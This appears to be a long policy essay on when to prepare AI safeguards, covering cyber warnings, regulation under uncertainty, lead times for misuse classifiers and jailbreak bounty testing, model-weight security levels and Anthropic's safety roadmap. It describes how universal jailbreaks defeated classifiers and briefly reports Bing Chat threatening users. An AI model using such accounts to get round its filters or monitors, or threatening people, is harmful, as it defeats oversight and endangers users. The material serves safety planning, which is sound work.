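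The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and the attacks were easy to detect. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restrictions on AI developers. It is also evidence that acting late does harm, since organisations had known for years how to fix these weaknesses and many had not done so. In Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, the agency's head, Richard Horne, blames vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long". Delay has become more harmful, though the fixes cost no more than before, because an attacker's software can now find in minutes an exposed password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

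Commonly recommended defences may not protect organisations for much longer. On 1 December the NCSC responded to a new test by the AI Security Institute, in which models attacked a simulated company network that followed many of these defences and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168 (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). No security team was watching the network, and the NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it expects open models to have similar abilities during 2027, and now advises organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours instead of days. An organisation that needs new staff or software to patch that fast would have to start preparing before the first such attack.

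### Whether to demand strong evidence first

Some people would resolve the evidence dilemma by requiring strong evidence of harm before any regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this requirement favours delay even when the risk is real. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and researchers have no past cases of an unprecedented disaster to study. Companies also control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

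A good safety record can be weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Even if every launch had carried a 10 percent risk of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been 39 percent.

One historical argument draws on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies facing regulation called for more research and used the remaining uncertainty to postpone new rules. This kind of delay worsens the Collingridge dilemma, because an industry that has grown in the meantime has more money and employees to resist regulation.

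Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They argue that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule such as a ban. But it is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as duties to register large models, assess their risks or report incidents, because these produce the missing evidence. On this view, even a crude computation threshold is acceptable for registration, since a company covered by mistake only has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

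The seventeen academics and industry researchers who called for "evidence-based" AI policy in 2024 asked for a high standard of proof only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues accept a similar standard for substantive rules, but object that five of the seventeen had not disclosed ties to companies. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

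The choice of historical cases is a bigger weakness. Tobacco and fossil fuels were harmful, so in hindsight every call for more evidence looks like an excuse. Encryption controls would suggest the opposite, that calls for more evidence can be justified. Learning how often they are justified would require comparing many early warnings, including those that proved wrong, and neither side has done this.

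Casper and colleagues also answer the objections that reporting duties are burdensome and that they lead to stricter rules. They say that major developers have already promised to do much of the work, and that stricter rules would follow only if policymakers found the new information persuasive. The first answer is less convincing for a small firm, which may have no staff for such work. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with the second. They support reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and other policies that produce evidence. They still disagree with Casper and colleagues about restrictions, arguing that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

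Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual method of multiplying each outcome's probability by how bad it would be. They argue that estimates of AI risk vary by orders of magnitude because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. If so, nobody can confidently compare the harm of acting too early with the harm of acting too late for the worst outcomes. But a government that waits is also making a choice about timing, and can defend it only with some view of what is likely and how bad it would be. Much like Mengesha and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This approach doesn't settle when to adopt a restriction that would be valuable in one future and harmful in another.

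### When lateness is worse

Acting too early is usually better than acting too late when the harm would be large and permanent and the measure is cheap and easy to withdraw. Such measures include repairing exposed systems, keeping tested backups and requiring developers to report serious incidents. If the forecast proves wrong, an agency can drop the reporting duty, and the repaired systems are still useful.

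The comparison can reverse when the measure may not fit the threat that arrives. The rule for choosing a readiness date assumed that the measure would work. Suppose instead that it has only a probability q of working, and is otherwise a burden for as long as it is in force. The acceptable chance of being late then rises from cE / (cE + cL) to

cE / (q × (cE + cL)).

In the earlier example, a late month costs nine times as much as an early one and the median crossing date is 24 months away, so a measure that is certain to work should be ready by month 11. If the measure has a 50 percent chance of working, the date moves to between month 14 and month 15, and at 20 percent it moves to month 24. Below 10 percent, the planner should not adopt the measure without better information. A late month still costs nine times as much as an early one whenever the measure works, but that is no longer enough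 to justify acting early. Instead of waiting, a planner can improve the measure's design to raise q, the chance that it works.

Acting too late may also be the smaller mistake when the harm is repairable and the rule would be hard to repeal. For example, a permanent licensing system for AI models could do more damage than the attacks it was adopted to prevent, if a few months of patching would stop those attacks.

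Timing is hardest when the harm would be permanent and the measure against it is hard to undo, as with a ban on publishing the weights of models that could help someone cause a pandemic. Nobody can recall weights published before the ban, but a ban that comes too early or is too broad may last long after its justification has gone. Lawmakers can reduce the second risk by making the ban expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. Such a ban does less harm if it proves unnecessary, so they can justify adopting it earlier.

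### Why an averted threat looks like a false alarm

When a safeguard works, the harm does not happen, and people may conclude that there was never any danger. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people decided the warnings had been exaggerated, while others thought the repairs had worked, and the lack of serious failures was consistent with both views.

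When a model has effective safeguards, a year without a serious incident is almost no evidence that the model is harmless. Suppose a new model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. Without safeguards, a dangerous model has an 80 percent chance of causing a serious incident within a year. Safeguards cut this to 8 percent, and a harmless model causes no incidents. After a year without an incident, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50 percent to 17 percent if it had no safeguards, but only to 48 percent if it did.

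A quiet period may also mean that a real threat has not yet arrived. In September 2026, the number of attacks could have made the Five Eyes' June warning look like a false alarm, but attacks were rising within weeks. The record number of patches over the summer may also have prevented some attacks, but the number of patches does not show how many.

Planners need evidence other than the absence of harm to tell these cases apart. They can look at what happened where the safeguard was missing. The graduates' copy of GPT-2, and later the full model, were available to everyone, and no wave of misuse followed, which suggests that the delay had prevented little. Developers can also count the dangerous requests that their filters block, although some come from curious or careless users. Testing models with the safeguards switched off is more direct. The AI Security Institute ran its December cyber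 test this way, so it learned what the models could do without waiting for someone to use them in an attack.

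## How long safeguards against misuse take to build

Anthropic took between nine and a half and twenty months to prepare its first full set of safeguards against biological misuse, depending on which event counts as the start. OpenAI took more than a year. Both companies publicly warned that a coming model might need such safeguards, but they did so less than five months before releasing one. A developer that started work only after such a warning would not have finished in time for the release.

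### Defining the harm

A team has to describe the harm first, because the training data, the filter and the tests all depend on that description. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, OpenAI worked with virologists and biosecurity specialists to identify the steps an attacker would have to complete and where a model's help mattered most. It then sorted biological requests into weapons work with almost no legitimate use, detailed help that could serve either a vaccine or a weapon, and general explanations. The second group is the hardest to set rules for, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and somebody has to decide how much detail the model may give.

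Few people can do this work. Both companies consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, so developers preparing for the same threshold may compete for the same experts. But the experts can begin long before the new model exists.

The description of the threat also determines how much work the safeguards require. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), an attacker without expertise would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on most questions in a field, rather than trying to block every fact anyone could look up. It also began with biological weapons alone. These choices made the task manageable, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be confident that attackers would need so many answers. If one short session is enough, the safeguards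 protect less than planned.

### Training data and filters

Language models now write most of the data used to train misuse filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of rules on what a filter should allow and block. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category in the constitution, and other models translate and rephrase them. When the rules change, engineers can generate the data again.

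The steps that rely on people are slower. Contractors supplied harmless questions to train the filter, and biologists with master's degrees and doctorates helped OpenAI write and check its test data. The team can prepare the test data while it generates the training data, since both depend only on the definition of harm.

The filters are smaller language models, called classifiers. In Anthropic's first design, one classifier read the user's request and another scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower model to judge them. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught 84 percent of the dangerous content, and about 35 percent of what it flagged was acceptable. A filter that blocks more is easy to build, but it also refuses more students and doctors, and much of the engineering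 time goes into this tradeoff.

Engineers can build a classifier and test it on an older model, because the classifier is separate from the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats results from two different Claude models as broadly comparable, citing evidence that the classifier matters more than the model it protects.

### Monitoring and trusted users

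Some classifiers check conversations after they have ended. They can be larger and more accurate than the live filters because no user is waiting, but they can't stop an answer from reaching the user. The company can build them at the same time as the live filters. It also needs people to review the flagged conversations.

Monitoring also depends on agreements with customers. A company can only check conversations it has kept, and Anthropic offers many customers a guarantee that it will store nothing. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an internal study of these guarantees, finished in March 2026. By May the company had begun a major project to change how it keeps data for certain future models. Adding engineers would not necessarily speed this up, because customers have to accept the new terms.

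Legitimate researchers sometimes need answers that the filters block. Anthropic checks by hand whether such a user's organisation is genuine, has followed its rules and has adequate computer security. This vetting can run in parallel with work on the classifiers, but it grows with the number of applicants. OpenAI was still building its own vetting scheme when it released ChatGPT agent. Delays in vetting don't make the public less safe, but they leave vaccine researchers with a restricted model.

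### Adversarial testing and repair

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means paying people to try to defeat the safeguards. It takes a long time because each serious failure leads to a repair and another test. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed each of these or, on review, judged the content acceptable. FAR.AI, an outside research group, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the safeguards and found three partial weaknesses.

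Better safeguards take longer to test. According to Cunningham and colleagues, testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each universal jailbreak they found against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Against an improved design, they found only one, after 100 hours. A two-week test would have exposed the first system but might have found nothing wrong with the second.

The team also has to test how the filter is connected to the product. In one early trial, a software error kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it, which made it look as though a tester had found a universal jailbreak.

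Developers need to be ready to repair safeguards at launch, because some attacks will succeed. Anthropic can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but putting it into production may take days. The company allows one to ten days for an adjustment and weeks to months for a new kind of defence. In one experiment, engineers trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. The same change raised the false alarm rate on a test of advanced biology from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, so a hurried repair can cause the classifier to flag more legitimate scientific work.

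Even with these repair times, Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on as many as 10 to 20% of days. A filter is therefore ready when it starts to make attacks much harder, and the company has to keep a repair team for as long as it offers the model.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2023 to 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include security for the model weights, which has its own schedule. Anthropic dates the first version of its policy to September 2023 and its published plan for the safeguards to October 2024. Between those dates, it invited outsiders to attack a system it had not yet released, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

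| Date | Event | Months before activation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | First version of the policy takes effect | 20 |
| 8 August 2024 | Anthropic announces rewards for defeating unreleased safeguards | 9.5 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic publishes its plan | 7 |
| 3 February 2025 | Anthropic publishes its classifier results and opens a public test | 3.5 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet is released under the older protections | 3 |
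| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 is released under ASL-3 | 0 |

Twenty months is probably too high for the lead time, since engineers may not have started work when the policy took effect. Nine and a half months is too low, because there was already something to test by August 2024. The October plan had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, and the detection and repair of jailbreaks. The system Anthropic activated seven months later included all four.

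The main test of the classifiers lasted two months. Anthropic invited 405 people to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody found such a method.

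The version they attacked was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to run. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. This version used 23.7 percent more computing power than an unguarded model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. That increase, about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

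The 3,000 hours of human testing are therefore weak evidence about the smaller version. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public test with eight questions on chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. The classifiers it put into production in May were smaller still, and the company warned that they might be weaker than the ones people had tested.

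After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic committed in advance to using ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model, partly so that it could start improving them sooner. It offered testers up to $25,000 to attack the updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That round was due to end on 18 May, four days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

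Before Claude Opus 4 was available, Anthropic needed a definition of the harm, training data, working classifiers, a group of experienced testers, a way to vet users and a repair procedure. It could develop all of these with older models. If it had started only after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safeguards would not have been ready until December 2025, even by the shortest estimate of the lead time. Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 by more than six months or release it with the older protections.

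### How much notice the forecasts gave

OpenAI first warned clearly about biological risks in February 2025, in the safety documentation for its deep research tool. It said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, and it expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future". It repeated the warning in June. ChatGPT agent, released in July, was the first model it treated as High in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

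The cyber warning followed in December. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, rose from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. OpenAI first applied the High level in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

| Warning | Date of warning | Level first applied | Notice |
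|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 2.9 months |
| OpenAI, biology (first) | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 4.7 months |
| OpenAI, biology (second) | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 1 month |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 1.9 months |

Anthropic's warning was the weakest of the four. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said only that there was a real possibility that near-future models would need ASL-3. The third column gives the dates of precautionary decisions, so models may have crossed the threshold earlier or later.

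Google DeepMind disclosed its first biological early warning, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, only when it released the model in August 2025. The disclosure may still have given the public some notice before a model crosses the threshold itself, because an early warning is supposed to come first.

The developers' own teams had longer than the table suggests. OpenAI built the safeguards for ChatGPT agent on "more than a year of efforts", so the work began no later than July 2024, at least seven months before the company's first public warning. The warnings mattered more to people outside the developers. In February 2025 OpenAI also asked for better physical security for dangerous materials. Anyone who began work on that request had less than five months before ChatGPT agent was released, and anyone who first heard the warning in June had 29 days.

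For cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level, rather than naming a date. A rule like this works even when the forecast is poor, because the safeguards have to be ready for every release. It leads to more unnecessary preparation, but there was little here, since the level applied within two months.

OpenAI gave even less notice for Critical, the level above High. In 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had been at High. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, so it had more than two years to plan for this possibility, but the public did not learn that a model might have reached Critical until the test results were in.

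### Costs and strength in 2026

The computation needed to run the filters has fallen sharply. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a second generation of Anthropic's classifiers. The engineers first had a larger classifier read the request and the answer together, which made the system stronger but increased the computation it needed by about 50 percent. They then added a first stage that uses little computation, checks every conversation, and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, this stage reuses calculations that the main model has already made.

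Together these changes cut the extra computing to less than a fortieth of what the most demanding version needed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 percent extra computing and a 0.05 percent refusal rate on harmless requests. Eleven months earlier, in February 2025, those figures were 23.7 percent and 0.38 percent. A developer can have a working filter much sooner than one that uses little enough computing to run on every conversation. The low-compute first stage also relies on the internal activity of one particular model, so engineers have to retrain it for each new model and can't do so until that model exists.

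It's less certain how much stronger the new system is. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and no universal jailbreak. The older system had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find an average of between three and four in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards during this series of tests, which makes the comparison less reliable.

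### Which steps automation has shortened

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had automated the search for jailbreaks. It compared its system with the best human submissions to the rewards programmes it ran between April and September. The comparison used eight questions and three successive generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers took weeks to months. Anthropic had set this goal in February with a deadline of January 2027, so building the system took under eight months rather than the ten and a half it had allowed.

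Testing is the slowest part of the cycle of testing and repair, so speeding it up lets a team complete more cycles. If a round of human testing takes two months and each repair takes ten days, a team can complete about five cycles a year. If testing takes only two days, the team can complete about thirty. Repair then takes up most of each cycle, so further gains have to come from getting new classifiers into production faster.

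Attackers can automate their search too. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the rewards programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the new classifiers. As such tools spread, a filter that would once have lasted months may need repair within days.

Automation has saved less time on the steps that depend on agreement between people. Experts still have to decide which biological questions are too dangerous to answer, customers have to accept new rules on stored data, and staff have to vet each laboratory that asks for an exemption. A developer preparing for a new threshold should start these steps first, since it can reuse much of its existing software for the filter and the tests.

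## Scheduling security upgrades and other safety goals by date

Protecting model weights usually takes longer than building filters, and the protection has to be in place earlier, while the developer is still training the model. The strongest security depends on buildings, chips and staff checks, which software engineers can't speed up.

### RAND's security levels

Most plans for protecting weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report for which RAND interviewed 32 experts. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level describes the attacker a system could probably withstand. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, lists the resources RAND assumes each attacker has.

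| Level | Attacker | Budget | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million | Months |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in a standard operation | Up to $10 million | About a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Years |

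The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, partly because leading states know of many unreported software flaws.

In 2024 RAND judged that developers could complete most of its urgent security measures within about a year if they prioritised them. These include moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outside experts to attempt a theft. Defences against the most capable states (SL5) might take five years, a figure RAND offered only as an example. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

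The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a developer can be ready years sooner than RAND's example suggests. If the second group is right, starting earlier would not stop such an operation, though better security would still keep out weaker attackers.

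RAND normally advises developers to finish one security level before paying for the next. But it says a developer that must move up several levels within a few years may need to identify the higher-level measures that take longest and start on them immediately.

### Why the highest levels take years

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and government security specialists, has drafted a list of these slow measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the building. Rooms that give access to the weights must have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings and shielding against radio signals, and they can't have windows unless safety codes require them. Builders should install as much of the shielding as they can during construction, which means a company that has already finished its data centre can't add it quickly.

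The chips that run the models need security features too, such as memory that the rest of the computer cannot read. Chip makers take years to develop these features, and an AI developer has to ask for them while the maker is still designing the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs generally don't protect against physical attacks.

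The draft standard also requires the company to cut its research network off from the outside world and limit how fast data can leave the part that holds the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who had defeated every other defence would still need about 231 days to copy them. But the same limit would obstruct training one model across several sites, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. A company that expects to need SL5 may therefore have to build one very large site instead of several linked ones, and choose the site years before the model exists.

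Staff vetting adds another delay. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, imagines a company that is 98 percent sure, for each of its 50 employees, that the person would not steal the weights. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. If only ten can, it is 18 percent. The calculation treats the employees as independent, and the 98 percent is only an illustration, but it shows why reducing access is urgent. The people who keep their access need thorough checks. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-lead, says US government clearances are too slow for AI companies, which also employ many people who are not US citizens. The draft standard creates private checks instead, but leaves open whether they can be good enough without government help. If they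 can't, a company may have to wait for a new law before it can vet its staff properly.

Strict security slows research even after it is in place. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes researchers waiting for permission to run experiments, losing access to other teams' results, and being unable to take data out of the secure network. Safety research may be slowed most, since much of it requires wide access to the newest models. Introducing strict security early therefore has a larger downside than introducing a filter early, because each unnecessary month may also delay work on other safeguards. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity.

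Even excellent security for model weights does not protect the research ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on such an idea in a brief conversation. A limit on outgoing data that delays a two-terabyte transfer for months would not stop a few lines of code.

### Timetables for SL4 and SL5

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving firmly into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, roughly three to five years after its founding in March 2025. A company with that option should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

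Under this plan, a company spends years on construction, procurement and vetting, but can postpone the final six months of preparation until it knows more. Many of the slow steps are also expensive. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government share the cost. It would begin with small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them, then build full-scale data centres for tens of billions of dollars. If a forecast failed, the pilot facilities could also house a model that was found to need protection only after training.

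Dean gives a much shorter estimate, about 12 months from SL3 to SL5. This estimate assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are better than people at cybersecurity. In the scenario, the effort begins only after China has stolen an American company's weights. AI could probably find software flaws much faster, but it may do less to speed up construction or background checks.

The Task Force mainly wants SL5 for companies that are close to automating AI research, since states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage models that can automate it. If such models arrive in early 2027, companies would have needed to start work on SL5 in early 2024, before RAND had published its full report, even with a lead time of only three years.

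### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic uses early 2027 as a planning date. Since February 2026, its safety framework has required it to publish a list of safety goals, most with target dates. In this list, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The company expects to meet most of its goals by then.

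Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the threshold more exactly. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase.

Anthropic plans for an early date, following the rule for cases where being late is much worse than being early. But "plausible" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the schedule is. Anthropic gave the same date in February and in October, so the time left to prepare shrank from about a year to a few months.

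The table combines the current roadmap with the company's archive of former goals.

| Goal | Original date | Revised date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, announced 2 April |
| Moonshot Phase 1: list the parts, costs and timelines of an isolated research network | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
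| Moonshot prototype to check which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July |
| Alignment: systematic checks that models follow Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Partly done, then retired |
| Red-teaming that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished 6 October |
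| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of all critical development work | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Broad security upgrade | 1 July 2027 | None | Open |
| Proposal on outside evaluators working inside companies | 15 December 2026 | None | Open, added in October |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open, added in October |

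Phase 1 slipped by four and a half months because Anthropic moved its staff to the broad security upgrade, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation slows work, and had looked into the systems that would take longest to change. It had done little on physical security, although buildings are among the slowest parts of SL5 to complete. It then added data centre security to the goal due in July 2027, less than nine months away.

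Anthropic retired the alignment goal 18 days after its due date. The company had made alignment assessments a regular practice and kept updating its public constitution, which states how Claude should behave. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. That is a fair reason to stop, but Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended.

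The goals Anthropic met on time were mostly reports, proposals and prototypes, along with a new testing system. The three oldest goals still open require changes to the company's daily operations, which involve more people and are harder to finish by a set date.

### A security deadline after the forecast date

The broad security upgrade is due on 1 July 2027, months after the date by which Anthropic is planning for research automation. The upgrade is not on the company's list of what it expects to have ready by the time that automation arrives. If a model crosses the threshold in February, Anthropic will have a system that can do much of its researchers' work about five months before the upgrade is due. States would have more reason than ever to steal the system's weights during those months, and the upgrade would not undo a theft that had already happened.

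The start date explains much of the gap. Anthropic published the goal in February 2026, a little over 16 months before its deadline. If the work takes that long, the company would have had to start in about September 2025 to finish by February 2027. Moving staff from Phase 1 may have saved some time, but in May Anthropic still did not expect to complete the upgrade within a few months. In November it decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but six weeks would cover less than a third of a five-month gap.

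Even if Anthropic meets the July deadline, its level of protection would be uncertain, because it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. According to its policy, developers at this threshold would probably need security roughly equal to SL4, but this is only among its recommendations to the industry.

Early 2027 is the early end of Anthropic's forecast, so the upgrade may still be finished in time. But a company that schedules its other goals around the early date also needs a plan for the months when the security upgrade is late. It could limit which employees and AI agents use the new model, keep the model in a small isolated facility, or slow development.

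### Goals or commitments

Anthropic describes the roadmap's targets as public goals that it will openly grade, not hard commitments. It can change them but says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to meet it. It must report changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

Anthropic argues that public dates are a "forcing function". Many of the goals need departments with different managers to put the same work first, sometimes against commercial priorities, and a published deadline makes it harder for any of them to delay it. The company says its earlier policy had this effect on its ASL-3 protections. But that policy also implied that the company would hold a model back if the protections were not ready. A missed roadmap goal leads only to a public explanation, so the success of ASL-3 is weak evidence that dates alone will work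 as well.

GovAI thinks the roadmap adds significant value. The old policy set broad standards for future models without saying how Anthropic would meet them. The roadmap sets dated goals, which outsiders can compare with results. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly measures or a pause. But GovAI objects that Anthropic chooses its own goals and grades its own progress. It suggests the company could at least commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap.

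Mowshowitz is more critical and calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He argues that it works only if people trust Anthropic, because the company can revise the plan and nothing in it blocks the release of a model. He also worries that a company with no duty to pause will not maintain the practical ability to do so. On automated research, he objects that the goals address theft, misuse and bad behaviour but not the main danger, a very rapid increase in capability. In October, Anthropic added a goal on the pace of AI development that addresses this danger, but so far the company has promised only a policy proposal or an explanation of why there isn't one.

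The delay to Phase 1 is a good test of both positions. A binding deadline would have kept security staff on a project that Anthropic considered less useful, so flexibility probably helped. A minimum number of staff across all the safety goals would have allowed the same move while preventing the company from transferring those people to product work. The data retention goal supports the critics more. Anthropic declined to set a public date for the project that followed its report, saying its internal processes would create enough pressure. Outsiders therefore have no deadline to judge that project against.

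Public grading works best for goals whose results outsiders can see, such as publishing a policy proposal. Outsiders can't inspect an isolated network or count completed security improvements, so an independent check of those results would be more useful than a more precise date.

### Plans from other developers

Other developers' published security plans have mostly depended on capabilities instead of dates. Nevo reviewed two of them in 2025. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, a level that would not stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. In his reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

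OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues. If SL5 becomes available only in 2028 or 2029 and takes another six months to switch on, these systems could arrive a year or more before the security that the Task Force designed for them.

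## Early-warning tests and safety margins

A developer that doesn't trust any forecast of when its models will cross a dangerous-capability threshold can test them often and start preparing when one comes close. It uses early-warning tests, which are easy enough that a model should pass them before it reaches the threshold. The safety margin is the gap between the capability level that triggers the warning and the threshold. Developers have mostly measured this gap in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With a 6-fold margin, effective compute has to grow sixfold between the warning and the crossing.

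The safety margin has to last as long as the preparation takes. To work out how many months a margin will last, a planner still needs a forecast of how fast models are improving.

### Setting up a warning

Evaluators first need a proxy, an easier task that a model would learn to do before the dangerous one. In October 2024 Anthropic set a threshold that a model would reach if, for example, it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The proxy was a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, since a model that failed at these could hardly replace a researcher. Anthropic aimed to have its stricter security finished, or nearly finished, by the time a model could do these tasks.

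The evaluators then choose the alert level, the score at which preparation starts. To place it at a 6-fold margin, they must estimate how a model with a sixth of the effective compute needed for the threshold would score. They can plot the scores of earlier models against effective compute and extend the line, but no model has reached the threshold yet, so they can't check where the line should end. If they are off by a factor of two in effective compute, the real margin is 3-fold or 12-fold.

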